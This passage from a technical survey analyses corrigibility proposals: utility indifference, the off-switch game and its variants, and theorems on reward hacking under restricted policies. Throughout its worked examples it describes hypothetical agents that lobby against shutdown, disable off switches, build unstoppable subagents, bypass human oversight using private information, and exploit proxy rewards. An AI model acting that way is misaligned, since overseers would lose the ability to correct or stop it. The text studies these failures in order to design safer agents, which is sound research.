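More generally, let the compensation be $\theta$, and suppose that interfering with the button changes $p$ by $\Delta$ in either direction and costs the agent $c$. The agent has no reason to interfere as long as

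$$|100 - \theta| < \frac{c}{\Delta}$$

With $\Delta = 0.5$, if interfering reduces the agent's utility by 5, any compensation between 90 and 110 works. If the reduction is 0.5, the compensation has to lie between 99 and 101. If there is no reduction, only 100 works, and even then the agent is merely indifferent. Soares and colleagues note in a footnote that a nearly correct value may be enough when manipulation greatly reduces the agent's utility, and that the value has to be more accurate as this reduction gets smaller. A more capable agent would presumably find ways to interfere that lose less utility.

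A simulation by Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, illustrates tuning by hand. An agent runs a car factory and values petrol cars at 2 each until people press a button, and at −2 afterwards. It values electric cars at 1 throughout. It can also build nine cars in a time step instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. With these values, it lobbies for delay. When Holtman raises the value of electric cars after the press to 1.5, the agent still lobbies for delay. At 2 it stops lobbying, and at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier press.

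Holtman describes lobbying as exactly suppressed at 2, but he tried values half a unit apart. At 1.9, delaying the press by a full time step would gain the agent only $10 \times 0.1 = 1$. One lobbying action delays it by less than that, and the agent gives up a petrol car worth 2 to take it. There should therefore be a narrow band around 2 in which the agent does not lobby, but his values were too widely spaced to reveal it.

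Disabling the button and pressing it might also each bring a small benefit. In that case, no value of $\theta$ removes both incentives, because lowering $\theta$ enough to stop the agent from pressing the button makes disabling it more attractive. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers this possibility while examining agents that defer to people because they are uncertain what people want. In his example, there is a 5 percent chance that a fault in the AI's reward function causes the human a loss of 50. The expected loss of 2.5 is more than the human can gain in the remaining cases, but a working shutdown button would make the AI worth using.

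Carey tries two placements of the compensation. In one, the AI's reward for shutting down equals the reward it would expect after reaching the state where the button works. This works if avoiding that state slightly reduces the AI's reward. If avoiding it slightly increases the reward, the faulty AI avoids it, and no instructions from the human can give the game a positive expected value. Carey thinks the second case is just as realistic, since the AI might find another use for the button's hardware.

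The other placement sets the compensation equal to what the AI would expect if it avoided shutdown. The AI is then exactly indifferent, and often no action is uniquely best. A designer could break ties by making the AI defer to the human, but Carey points out that the AI would then defer whenever its actions could change the probability of shutdown, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy.

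Holtman found the same tipping point in his factory, even when the balance was exact. If disabling the button cut that step's production by 1 percent, the agent left it alone, but if it raised production by 1 percent, the agent was willing to disable it. He proposes making interference difficult. For example, the agent could be built to stop when it no longer receives signed messages from a remote centre, so that staying on against people's wishes would require breaking the encryption or attacking the centre. This is sensible engineering, but the design's safety then depends on an estimate of what the agent can do easily.

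### When the agent computes the compensation

Defenders of utility indifference can reply that nobody has to tune the number, because the agent can compute it from its own expectations. Holtman credits this idea to Armstrong's later work. At the moment of the press, Holtman's factory agent adds what it predicts it would have earned without a press and subtracts what it predicts it will earn after one. In the simulations he reports, lobbying disappeared whether one lobbying action could move the press by a fifth of a time step or by five steps.

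This completely removes one kind of error. If the agent estimates that continuing is worth 120 when it is worth 100, it also sets its compensation at 120 and remains indifferent. The compensation has to match the estimate the agent uses to choose its actions, but neither has to be accurate.

Expectations can change, however. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. If continuing is now worth 150 and the compensation is still 100, the agent will give up as much as 25 in value to cut the probability of a button press from 0.5 to 0. The compensation has to be recomputed for every history the agent might experience.

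A subtler problem is that an approximate agent, such as a trained network, might estimate the value of continuing differently when it plans than when it calculates compensation. If the two estimates have independent errors of about 1, they will typically differ by about 1.4, and an agent that can cut $p$ by 0.5 will interfere if doing so sacrifices less than 0.7 in value. An ideal Bayesian agent's estimate today equals the average of the estimates it expects to have tomorrow, so recomputing the compensation term creates no predictable gap. Holtman says his proof also covers agents that are still learning, provided their predictions are internally consistent at each moment. Whether a trained network would be consistent enough is an empirical question.

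Armstrong proved that coarse estimates need not upset the balance. An AI that cannot yet tell two histories apart can balance them as a group and refine the calculation later. But his proof assumes that the chance event is independent of everything before it. This assumption is reasonable for a quantum measurement, but not for a person who decides whether to press a button based on what the agent does.

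Another problem arises if the agent is sure that someone will press the button, because calculating its expected utility given no press then involves dividing zero by zero. Armstrong warned of this, and Holtman's simulated agents ran into it because they predict the press perfectly. When Holtman had the simulator use zero for the undefined value, the lobbying came back. His own term avoids the problem by comparing two imagined futures from the moment of the press, without assuming that the press did not happen.

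### Failures under perfect balance

Some failures occur even when the compensation has no errors. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that just watches expects 5. Soares and colleagues show that their agent would rather build a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. With the arm in place, an unpressed button means the coin landed heads, so $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}]$ rises to 10. The agent acts as if it could prevent bad luck by arranging to be shut down when it is unlucky. Armstrong's original setting rules this out by assuming that nothing the agent does can link the measurement to the coin, so this independence assumption is more than a technical convenience.

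Holtman's term weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it. His agent considers the odds of a bet and ignores the arm, so it no longer takes bad bets. But when building the arm takes no resources, the agent will still take a good bet with the arm attached, which breaks the third criterion.

Perfect balance also makes the agent neglect its own shutdown equipment. Since $U_S$ has dropped out of its expected utility, the agent's first action doesn't depend on anything that matters only after a button press. Suppose the agent can write either of two versions of control software for heavy machinery. The first is worth 100 to it but ignores shutdown commands, which has a value of −1,000 under $U_S$. The second is worth 99.99 and obeys them. The agent chooses the first. Soares and colleagues trace this failure to a conflict between their criteria, because an agent that acts exactly like a $U_N$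 maximizer before a press cannot also give up some $U_N$ to make its subagents obey.

Holtman's factory agent has the same fault. It will not give up one car to save the equipment it needs to build electric cars after the shutdown button is pressed. He restores the incentive to save the equipment by adding a large penalty whenever an agent pursuing the shutdown goal would do too badly from the current state. The penalty also stops the agent from building a second petrol-car line that cannot be switched off. It does not cover a line that makes only petrol engines, because the shutdown goal counts finished cars. Holtman expects advanced agents to want control over their subagents anyway, which is plausible, but he does not prove it.

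He also tried multiplying the compensation by 0.9. The agent then cared enough about what happens after a press to avoid building the unstoppable line, but it began to lobby a little. In this case the exact balance caused the neglect, so a more accurate calculation would not have helped.

Subtracting a utility creates one more problem. The LessWrong wiki's article *utility indifference* advises against ever putting a negative sign in front of a utility function, and Holtman's work illustrates why. An early version of his proof assumed that nothing in the world reacts to which reward function is stored inside the agent. He could not complete the proof without this assumption, so he asked whether the agent could make it false. It could, by building a device that would sabotage electric-car production if the agent's stored reward function were the shutdown goal alone. The device would never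 go off in reality, but it would lower the predicted value that the formula subtracts, which raises the agent's compensation.

Holtman then redesigned the term so that the proof no longer needs the assumption. This is robustness analysis, though he does not call it that. The redesigned proof still assumes that the agent can keep its reward function intact, and he doubts that any proof could avoid some version of this assumption. He also acknowledges that an agent can meet every criterion in his paper and still lobby for other reasons.

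### The conditions of a safety proof

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, ask when utility indifference would keep a person in control. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it shuts down on request, could be shut down at any time without causing harm on average, and ensures that the human stays vigilant. A vigilant human asks for shutdown whenever they would expect that to be better than letting the agent continue. Their Proposition 16 shows that utility indifference produces a weak form of shutdown instructability under four conditions.

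The first condition is that the human remains vigilant whenever the agent makes its early decisions as if no shutdown request will come. Carey and Everitt call their main assumption a bridging assumption because it connects the agent's indifference to what the human knows and does. Indifference removes one motive for deceiving the human, but an agent could still mislead the human for another reason or fail to tell them what they need to know.

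The second condition is that the agent can still obey after any such early decision. This excludes the subagent problem by assumption, since an agent can no longer obey once it has built machinery that nobody can stop.

The third is that every instruction has a nonzero probability of occurring whatever the agent does, which rules out division by zero. The fourth is that shutting the agent down is never harmful on average under any policy, so the agent cannot protect itself by becoming indispensable.

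Exact balance is not listed as a condition because the algorithm builds it in by computing the compensation from true expectations. Even with exact balance, the guarantee is weak because it covers only shutdown requests that occur under the agent's policy. It does not establish that the agent would have obeyed a request it prevented.

Carey and Everitt compare this with causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent plans both for a world where it receives a shutdown request and for one where it doesn't, and treats which one occurs as outside its influence. Proposition 17 gives the full guarantee for this design. It drops the third condition and requires only that *some* obedient policy exists, so the agent has a reason not to build subagents that disobey. The proof still assumes that the resulting policy keeps the human vigilant and makes shutdown harmless. Both derivations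 use these two assumptions, which seem central to the guarantee. The requirement that every instruction be possible was needed only for one way of computing indifference.

### Proposals without exact balance

Several later proposals replace the equality with an inequality, most simply by dropping one of the criteria. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) no longer requires agents to avoid causing shutdown requests, on the grounds that it may be good for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. In the example above, any compensation of 100 or more would then remove the incentive to pay to prevent a press, so designers could err on the high side. The danger, as Soares and colleagues described, is that an agent causes harm in order to be switched off. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, accept a still stronger preference for shutdown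 and propose agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that the risk of manipulation can be overcome.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, keeps the ban on provoking shutdown but gives up far-sighted goals. His agent can refuse any update to its goals, including shutdown, without penalty. It scores each action by predicting how well its original goal would do if it refused, then adds a small bonus for accepting. Suppose that, if the agent refuses, the direct route to a target scores 10 and a detour to disable the shutdown signal scores 9. With a bonus of 0.1, the agent takes the direct route and accepts, for a score of 10.1. Any positive bonus makes the agent accept, and its size does not change which route is best because every route gets it.

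Errors in these predictions may lead the agent to take a poor route, but they do not give it a reason to refuse. Hudson notes that his method still does not strictly discourage an action that prevents updates and leaves the agent no worse off, so the designers have to make sure that disrupting the update channel leaves it at least slightly worse off.

A third approach makes obedience outweigh the task. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, calls balancing indifference nearly impossible and proposes an agent that prefers to stay on but has an absolute duty not to interfere with the button. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a quantitative version with five separate utilities. In order of weight, these reward deferring to the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. (Designs with incomplete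 preferences avoid the balance in another way, by giving up the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of options.)

Nayebi's weights only have to satisfy inequalities, so small errors do limited damage. He proves that in a single round the probability of a safety failure is at most

$$C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{plan}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}})$$

where the two errors measure how far the agent's planning and its learned utility are from the ideal, and $C$ depends on the gaps between the weights. If the task utility lies between −1 and 1, weights of 20, 12, 8, 4 and 1 give a $C$ of about 0.66 when the theorem's remaining constant takes its most favourable value. Errors of 0.02 each then limit the probability of failure to about 6.6 percent, and halving both errors halves the limit.

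Utility indifference lacks this gradual decline when interference is free. But $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in *any* possible history, which is much harder to keep small than the average error that developers usually measure. In the single-round model, the agent also waits for human approval before every action, which gives up much of the autonomy that Carey wanted to preserve. To show that the human benefits, Nayebi again assumes that the human is vigilant and that shutdown is harmless on average. His proof relies on a proposition by Carey and Everitt, so the two papers are not independent evidence that every proof needs these assumptions.

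## The off-switch game when the human errs and beliefs are wrong

Utility indifference relies on a term added to the agent's utility function that exactly offsets what the agent loses by shutting down. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) look for a reason an agent would accept shutdown without such a term. Their robot wants whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is, so it can treat a press of the off switch as evidence that its plan was bad.

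Other researchers have since varied most of the assumptions in this model, which makes it the clearest case of robustness analysis in alignment theory. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, describe the aim almost exactly, though without the philosophers' name for it. They ask how sensitive the result is to its assumptions in order to judge how far anyone can rely on it in the real world. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework in which a robot learns what a human values while trying to help.)

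### Why deferring costs nothing

The robot has a plan whose value to the human is $U$, and shutting down is worth 0. The human knows $U$ but the robot does not. The robot moves first. It can carry out the plan at once, which amounts to disabling its off switch, or it can switch itself off, or it can propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

A rational human allows the plan when $U$ is positive and presses the switch when $U$ is negative. Deferring therefore produces $U$ or 0, whichever is larger. Acting produces $U$ and shutting down produces 0, so neither can beat deferring, whatever $U$ turns out to be. Averaging over the robot's beliefs preserves the inequality:

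$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

The difference between the two sides is the robot's incentive to defer, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write as

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid U > 0]\,P(U > 0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U < 0]\,P(U < 0) \,\big\}$$

The first term is the advantage of deferring over shutting down, and the second is the advantage of deferring over acting. Both are positive if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

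Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 2 in expectation and shutting down is worth 0. Deferring is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$, because the human blocks the plan whenever it is bad. The incentive to defer is therefore $6 - 2 = 4$.

The robot's reason to defer depends on the human's choice being connected to the value of the plan. If the human pressed the switch on a coin toss, deferring would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a press to a lightning strike. The robot's uncertainty also matters. If it were certain that the plan was worth 10, acting and deferring to a rational human would both be worth 10, and any chance of human error would make acting better.

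### A human who makes mistakes

Now let the human choose wrongly with probability $q$, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is worth

$$0.6 \cdot (1 - q) \cdot 10 - 0.4 \cdot q \cdot 10 = 6 - 10q$$

This is more than 2 as long as $q$ is below 0.4, which is also the probability that the robot would be wrong if it acted on its own. Since a good plan gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot defers if the human makes fewer mistakes than it would.

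The robot's incentive to defer falls gradually from 4 to 0 as the human's error rate $q$ rises to 0.4. The error rate at which the robot stops deferring depends on how confident it is in its plan. If it thinks the plan is good with probability $p > 1/2$, it defers only when $q < 1 - p$. A robot that is 99 percent sure of its plan therefore defers only to a human who errs less than 1 percent of the time.

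*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) makes this point with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. A robot, Rob, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking has an expected value of 10 and asking first has an expected value of 18. Asking remains the better choice until Alice's error rate reaches about 31 percent. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, the expected values are 40 for booking and 40.5 for asking, so an error rate of about 1.2 percent is enough to make Rob book without asking.

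Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected something like this. They point out that a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. Their analysis of human error assumes that the robot's beliefs follow a normal distribution and that the human's mistakes follow a particular curve that makes serious mistakes rarer than trivial ones.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, remove both assumptions. They show that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's best choice depends on five numbers. These are the probability $p^+$ that the plan is good, its average values $e^+$ when good and $e^-$ when bad, and the probabilities $r^+$ and $r^-$ that the human chooses correctly in each case. With $p^- = 1 - p^+$, a robot that would otherwise act should defer when

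$$p^- r^- |e^-| > p^+ (1 - r^+)\, e^+$$

The left side is the expected loss that the human's vetoes prevent, and the right side is the expected gain that mistaken vetoes throw away. (The theorem as printed has $r^-$ where it should have $1 - r^-$, which would make deferring to a perfect human worth 2 in the example instead of 6. The last line of the proof is correct.)

The normal distribution and the error curve were therefore tractability assumptions. The general formula also shows that the type of error matters. In the example, a human who never blocks a good plan is worth consulting even if they catch only a few of the bad ones, but a human who blocks every bad plan is worth consulting only if they block fewer than two thirds of the good ones.

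In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making the robot more uncertain strengthened its deference but made it less useful. The robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched what correct Bayesian updating would give, and extra uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

### Costs, later rounds and other advisers

The original game also assumes that asking the human doesn't reduce the value of the outcome. If asking reduces it by 1 in the example, deferring to a perfect human is worth 5, which is still the best option. But a robot that is certain about the plan gains nothing from asking, so any reduction makes it act without asking, even if the human never errs. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, prove this for a version in which the human first sends the robot a set of stated preferences.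 They recommend that people who want a working off switch not penalize a robot for communicating.

Freedman and Gleave add that the original game lasts only one round, so a robot that accepts shutdown gives up no later opportunities. Suppose shutdown is permanent and the robot expects to do another 15 worth of good if it stays on. If the human considers only the present plan, deferring is worth $0.6 \times (10 + 15) = 15$ and acting is worth $2 + 15 = 17$, so the robot acts. A human who counted the later benefits would let even the bad plan go ahead, so deferring would also be worth 17. Later rounds therefore weaken the robot's reason to defer mainly when it believes the human undervalues the future.

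The model is also limited, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the human errs 20 percent of the time, deferring is worth 4. If the robot could instead disable its switch and consult a source that errs 10 percent of the time, it would get 5. The argument supports deferring to the best available judge of the plan, who may not be the person who controls the switch.

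The off-switch game also has only one robot. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether corrigibility carries over to groups of agents.

### Wrong beliefs and inexact updating

If the robot is sure that the human never errs, it doesn't need a correct prior. Deferring then produces the larger of $U$ and 0 in every case, so no beliefs about $U$ can make another option look better. Once the human might err, wrong beliefs can lead the robot to choose the worse option. Suppose the human in the example errs 10 percent of the time, but the robot thinks the figure is 45 percent. The robot acts without deferring and gets 2 on average, although deferring would have yielded 5.

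Neth regards this as a serious problem for the whole approach. The approach was appealing because the robot would defer while it learned, so designers would not have to write down the correct reward function. If deference depends on the robot's prior, designers have to get the prior right, which is presumably just as hard. Neth accepts that it is sensible for a robot with a reasonable prior to ignore a human's answer when it has good reason to distrust it, but a robot with a strange prior would reason the same way.

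The robot in Carey's shutdown example is uncertain about a parameter, $\theta$, but not about the formula that uses it, which may be wrong. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. In 10 percent of cases, a programming error has changed the minus sign in the robot's formula to a plus. The robot updates on the human's advice and believes, correctly, that the human nearly always recommends the best action. When $\theta$ is 1, the risky action causes a loss of 50 and the human advises against it. But according to the faulty formula, the risky action is better for both values of $\theta$, so the robot treats the advice as one of the human's rare mistakes. It ignores a command to shut down for the same reason.

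This robot fails because the human judges the plan by a different standard from the one the robot maximizes. Carey concludes that a robot would defer only if it were uncertain about everything that could matter.

Smitha Milli and colleagues propose a test for faulty models. The robot obeys for a trial period and keeps deferring afterwards if its model has predicted the human's orders badly. Carey describes a robot with a faulty model that would pass this test. It treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts every order perfectly during the trial, and then always performs the bad action. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would never shut down.

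Carey prefers a small, verified module that carries out shutdown commands whatever the rest of the system believes. In his example, the human could then ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeyed. This policy is worth 1 in the 90 percent of cases where the robot works and 0 in the rest, so it is worth 0.9 on average. The robot must still have no reason to avoid or disable the module, which is the problem that compensation for shutdown was meant to solve.

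Even a robot with the right model could not update exactly. Neth cites a proof that exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard, so no fast general method for it is known. Benavoli and colleagues tested how much exactness matters. In 1,000 simulations, a robot learned a person's utility function from 30 noisy comparisons and then decided whether to defer. A robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred. Three robots that tracked their uncertainty, with different degrees of approximation, made fairly similar decisions.

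These results suggest that exact updating is a tractability assumption, while some representation of uncertainty is part of the model's core. But the simulations do not cover errors like those Carey describes. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the human and the robot share a known prior, which they concede is unlikely in practice.

### What the human cannot see

In all these versions the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a robot may avoid oversight even when the human is perfectly rational and shares its goals.

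In their example, a robot has code for deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the robot knows whether the code is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

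If the robot always asks, the human cannot tell which type of code it has. The human therefore refuses on version 1.0, where the average result is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is +2. Averaged over all four cases, this policy is worth $(-1 + 5)/4 = 1$.

The robot can do better by running legacy code without asking and consulting the human only about modern code. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, so this policy is worth $(3 - 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75$. The robot bypasses the human in half of all cases because it knows something the human does not.

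Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal when the robot's observations add nothing to what the human already knows, even if the human doesn't know everything. The robot can also meet this condition by reporting everything it has observed. In the example, if the robot tells the human the type of code, the human can approve exactly the two good combinations, and always asking is worth $(3 + 5)/4 = 2$.

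Partial remedies can make the robot defer less. In another version of the example, the human initially sees only the first digit of the version number, and the robot always asks. When the human sees the full number, under the best joint policy the robot runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which letting the robot send one more possible message makes it switch from always asking to almost never asking. A change that makes the robot more useful may therefore reduce oversight.

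Nayebi gets the agent to defer in an adapted version of this game by rewarding deference directly and weighting it above the task. This avoids the counterexample, but deference then comes from the utility function the designer wrote and no longer follows from the agent's uncertainty about what the human wants.

### Several kinds of value

Benavoli and colleagues also drop the assumption that one number can measure everything the human cares about. If a plan saves money but reduces safety, the human may rank it neither above nor below shutting down. The robot can then compare options only by dominance. Roughly, one option dominates another if it is better in every respect that matters.

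With a rational human and an uncertain robot, no other option dominates deferring. This is weaker than the original theorem, in which deferring was the best choice, because other options, such as acting at once, may also be undominated. If the robot is certain about the values and the human makes random errors, another option always dominates deferring. Benavoli and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that robots will defer more often when there are several kinds of value to learn, because they will be less certain about them.

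A different kind of incomparability arises when the human can't distinguish options of similar value. Suppose the robot knows that its plan is worth 3. If the human can only detect differences greater than 5, they cannot choose, and the model includes a small penalty for this, so acting is better than deferring. If the human can detect any difference greater than 2, they approve the plan, and deferring is as good as acting. Whether a robot that is certain can defer therefore depends on how the model represents human error. It can defer to this human when the stakes are large enough, but it never defers to one who makes random errors.

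*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also uses a signalling game but attaches a shutdown instruction to every act. The robot has four possible actions, which include blocking its own shutdown and causing it, and the aim is to design a robot that does neither. (Non-Archimedean utilities allow one value to outweigh any amount of another.)

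### How the robot makes decisions

Neth argues that the original result needs a robot that maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update correctly. Without these assumptions, a robot may not want to learn what the human thinks.

One alternative is the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, which lets an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes. A simple version starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability. In the example with a 0.6 chance of +10, such a robot values acting at $-10 + 0.6^2 \times 20 = -2.8$, so it would rather shut down than act. It defers if the human's error rate is below about 26 percent, and otherwise switches itself off. Caution makes the robot less deferential here, but its failure to defer is harmless because it shuts down instead of acting.

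More worryingly, caution can also make the robot prefer to act without asking the human. Suppose the plan has a 0.9 chance of being good and the human errs 12 percent of the time. If the cautious robot asks and hears "no", there is still a 55 percent chance that the plan is good, but the robot will be too cautious to go ahead. It therefore values asking at only 6.03, compared with 6.2 for acting without asking.

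A robot that maximizes expected utility would never refuse free information in this way if it were sure it would update correctly and could still choose freely afterwards. But it might ignore what it learned. When Rob is fairly sure that Alice wants the hotel and her error rate is 2 percent, booking is still worth about 2.8 to him after she says no. Neth concludes that a robot can want to learn without being willing to defer.

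The robot's doubts about its own updating matter only if it has to interpret the human's answer and then choose. If the robot expects to do the opposite of what a perfect human wants with probability $\delta$, listening is worth $6 - 10\delta$ in the original example, the same as if the human erred with that probability.

The simplest case, however, needs fewer assumptions than Neth lists. If the human never errs and the veto takes effect automatically, the robot does not have to update. Deferring is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the plan is worth, so even the cautious robot has no reason to avoid it. Neth notes that once the model includes errors or aversion to information, it matters whether the human's answer takes effect automatically. The assumptions of expected utility and exact updating become important only in those cases.

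Neth adds that deferring most of the time may not be enough. Russell imagines a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. If a robot were confident enough to carry out this plan without asking, deferring on every other occasion would not undo the damage.

### The weakest core

For deferring never to be a worse choice, it is enough that the robot is certain of the following:

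- The human will veto the plan exactly when it is worse than shutting down, by the standard that the robot itself uses.
- Asking costs nothing, now or later.
- The veto takes effect automatically.

The robot only has to avoid options that are never better than deferring and sometimes worse. It needs no particular prior and does not have to update or maximize expected utility. It has a positive reason to defer only if it also thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

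No human meets the first condition, so any application has to rely on a weaker core. The weaker core requires that a robot that maximizes expected utility and would otherwise act expects, given everything it knows, that the human's vetoes will prevent more loss than the vetoes and the asking cause together. This allows for human error and private information, but it says little more than that a robot will defer when it expects deferring to be better. Neth describes the choice between the two cores as a dilemma for attempts to prove that AI is beneficial, since strong assumptions may not hold for real agents and weak ones do not prove much. In the example, a designer relying on the weaker core would have to show that the robot estimates the human's error rate at less than 40 percent, and that this estimate will stay below a threshold that falls as the robot becomes more confident in its plan.

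## Reward-hacking theorems under restricted and regularized policies

The robot in the off-switch game learns what the human wants while it acts. Developers more often choose a reward function first and then train an agent to score well on it. That function is usually a proxy for what they care about, and an agent can raise its proxy score while doing worse on the true reward, which researchers call reward hacking. In one well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game circled to collect power-ups instead of following the course.

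Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved that almost every proxy allows reward hacking if the agent can choose from all policies. They did not assume that the agent is optimal, so the fact that real systems aren't optimal is no objection to their theorem. The theorem does depend on which policies the agent can choose from, and later researchers have looked for guarantees that hold when training penalizes some policies or stops before it reaches them.

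### Proxies that reverse a ranking

Write $J(\pi)$ for the value of a policy $\pi$, also called its return. A proxy and a true reward are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

A proxy and the true reward are unhackable if no policy has a higher proxy return but a lower true return than another policy. Ties are allowed, so a proxy that gives every policy the same return is unhackable. So is one that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Neither case is of much interest, and the theorems are about whether other unhackable proxies exist.

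For example, a robot can clean any combination of the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, which have true rewards of 1, 1.5 and 2. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for each room is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any single room. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, even though they are worth less.

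Skalse and colleagues compare pairs of policies, not just the best ones, because nobody can reliably predict which policy training will produce. Training often settles on a suboptimal policy, but it can also suddenly find a much better one.

### Why mixtures make proxies hackable

Suppose policies A, B and C have true returns of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy returns of 0, 1 and 1. The proxy ties B with C but doesn't reverse the order of any pair, so it is unhackable on these three policies.

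Now let the agent choose randomly at the start, following A with probability 0.4 and C with probability 0.6. This mixture has a true return of 1.2 and a proxy return of 0.6. Switching to B raises the proxy return to 1 but lowers the true return to 1, so the proxy is now hackable.

The general argument works the same way. B has the same true return as an even mixture of A and C, but the same proxy return as C alone. Any mixture with more than 50 but less than 100 percent C is therefore better than B by the true reward and worse by the proxy. Such reversals are impossible only if every policy matches the same mixture on both rewards, in which case the two rewards rank all policies identically.

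A policy that tosses one coin at the start has to remember the result, but Skalse and colleagues also prove the theorem for policies without memory, which choose each action afresh from fixed probabilities. It holds for any set of these policies that contains an open set, which means roughly that the set includes some policy and every policy with slightly different probabilities. On such a set, an unhackable proxy either gives every policy the same return or ranks them all correctly.

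The cleaning robot illustrates this too. With the kitchen worth 2, the proxy was safe as long as the robot either always cleaned a given room or never did. But a robot that always cleans the attic and cleans the bedroom half the time gets a higher proxy reward than one that cleans only the kitchen (1.5 compared with 1) and a lower true reward (1.75 compared with 2).

The theorem still applies when the agent is restricted to good policies, because the policies within any fixed margin of the best return contain an open set. The policies that take one action at least 99 percent of the time in every state also contain an open set. The theorem holds for every finite MDP, whatever its transition probabilities.

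However, its conclusion is weaker than it may sound. As Skalse and colleagues note, a hackable proxy need not lead to any hacking, because training may never compare the two policies involved. For example, the proxy would undervalue a policy that solves climate change, but a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to come across one. They suggest a weaker standard that ignores reversals in which the true return falls by less than some $\varepsilon$. This would help little in the three-policy example, where moving to B from a mixture with 99 percent C raises the proxy return by 0.01 and lowers the true return by 0.98.

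They recommend that developers use a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, and then validate the policy before deploying it.

### The exception for finite sets

An environment with finitely many states and actions has finitely many policies if each policy must always take the same action in the same state. Skalse and colleagues prove that a finite set of policies allows interesting unhackable proxies. They do this by gradually changing the true reward into its negative. Two policies must tie before their order can reverse, so stopping at the first tie gives an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward.

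*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a gap in this theorem. With only two policies, the first tie gives both the same return, so the proxy is constant. This also happens with more policies if their visit counts lie on a single line. A policy's visit counts are the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The corrected theorem excludes both cases. The three-policy example satisfies the new condition. B's true return is halfway between those of A and C. If the visit counts lay on a line, B's return would be halfway between theirs for every reward, but its proxy return is 1 instead of 0.5.

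The proxies that this proof constructs work only at exact values. If C's proxy return is 1.01 instead of 1, the proxy ranks all three policies correctly and is no longer an interesting case, and if it is 0.99, the proxy is hackable.

A developer would do better to aim for a proxy that ranks a finite set of policies correctly, since this can tolerate errors. When the true returns are 0, 1 and 2, any proxy with an error below 0.5 on each return preserves their order. But the gaps between returns, and so the errors a proxy can have, tend to shrink as the set grows, and a world with 20 states and two actions already has over a million deterministic policies. Language models also sample their words from probability distributions, so their policies aren't confined to a finite set.

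A developer choosing among ten saved versions of a model has a finite set of policies. But to check that the proxy ranks them correctly, she would have to measure their true returns, and she could then use those to choose.

### A penalty for leaving the base policy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on human judgements and then train a language model to score well on it. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a base policy $\pi_0$, which is the language model before this training. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

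$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x) \ln \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

where $x$ ranges over possible outputs. The divergence is zero when the policies are identical and grows as the new policy favours outputs that the base policy rarely produces. The hope is that the reward model is accurate near the base policy, where its training data came from.

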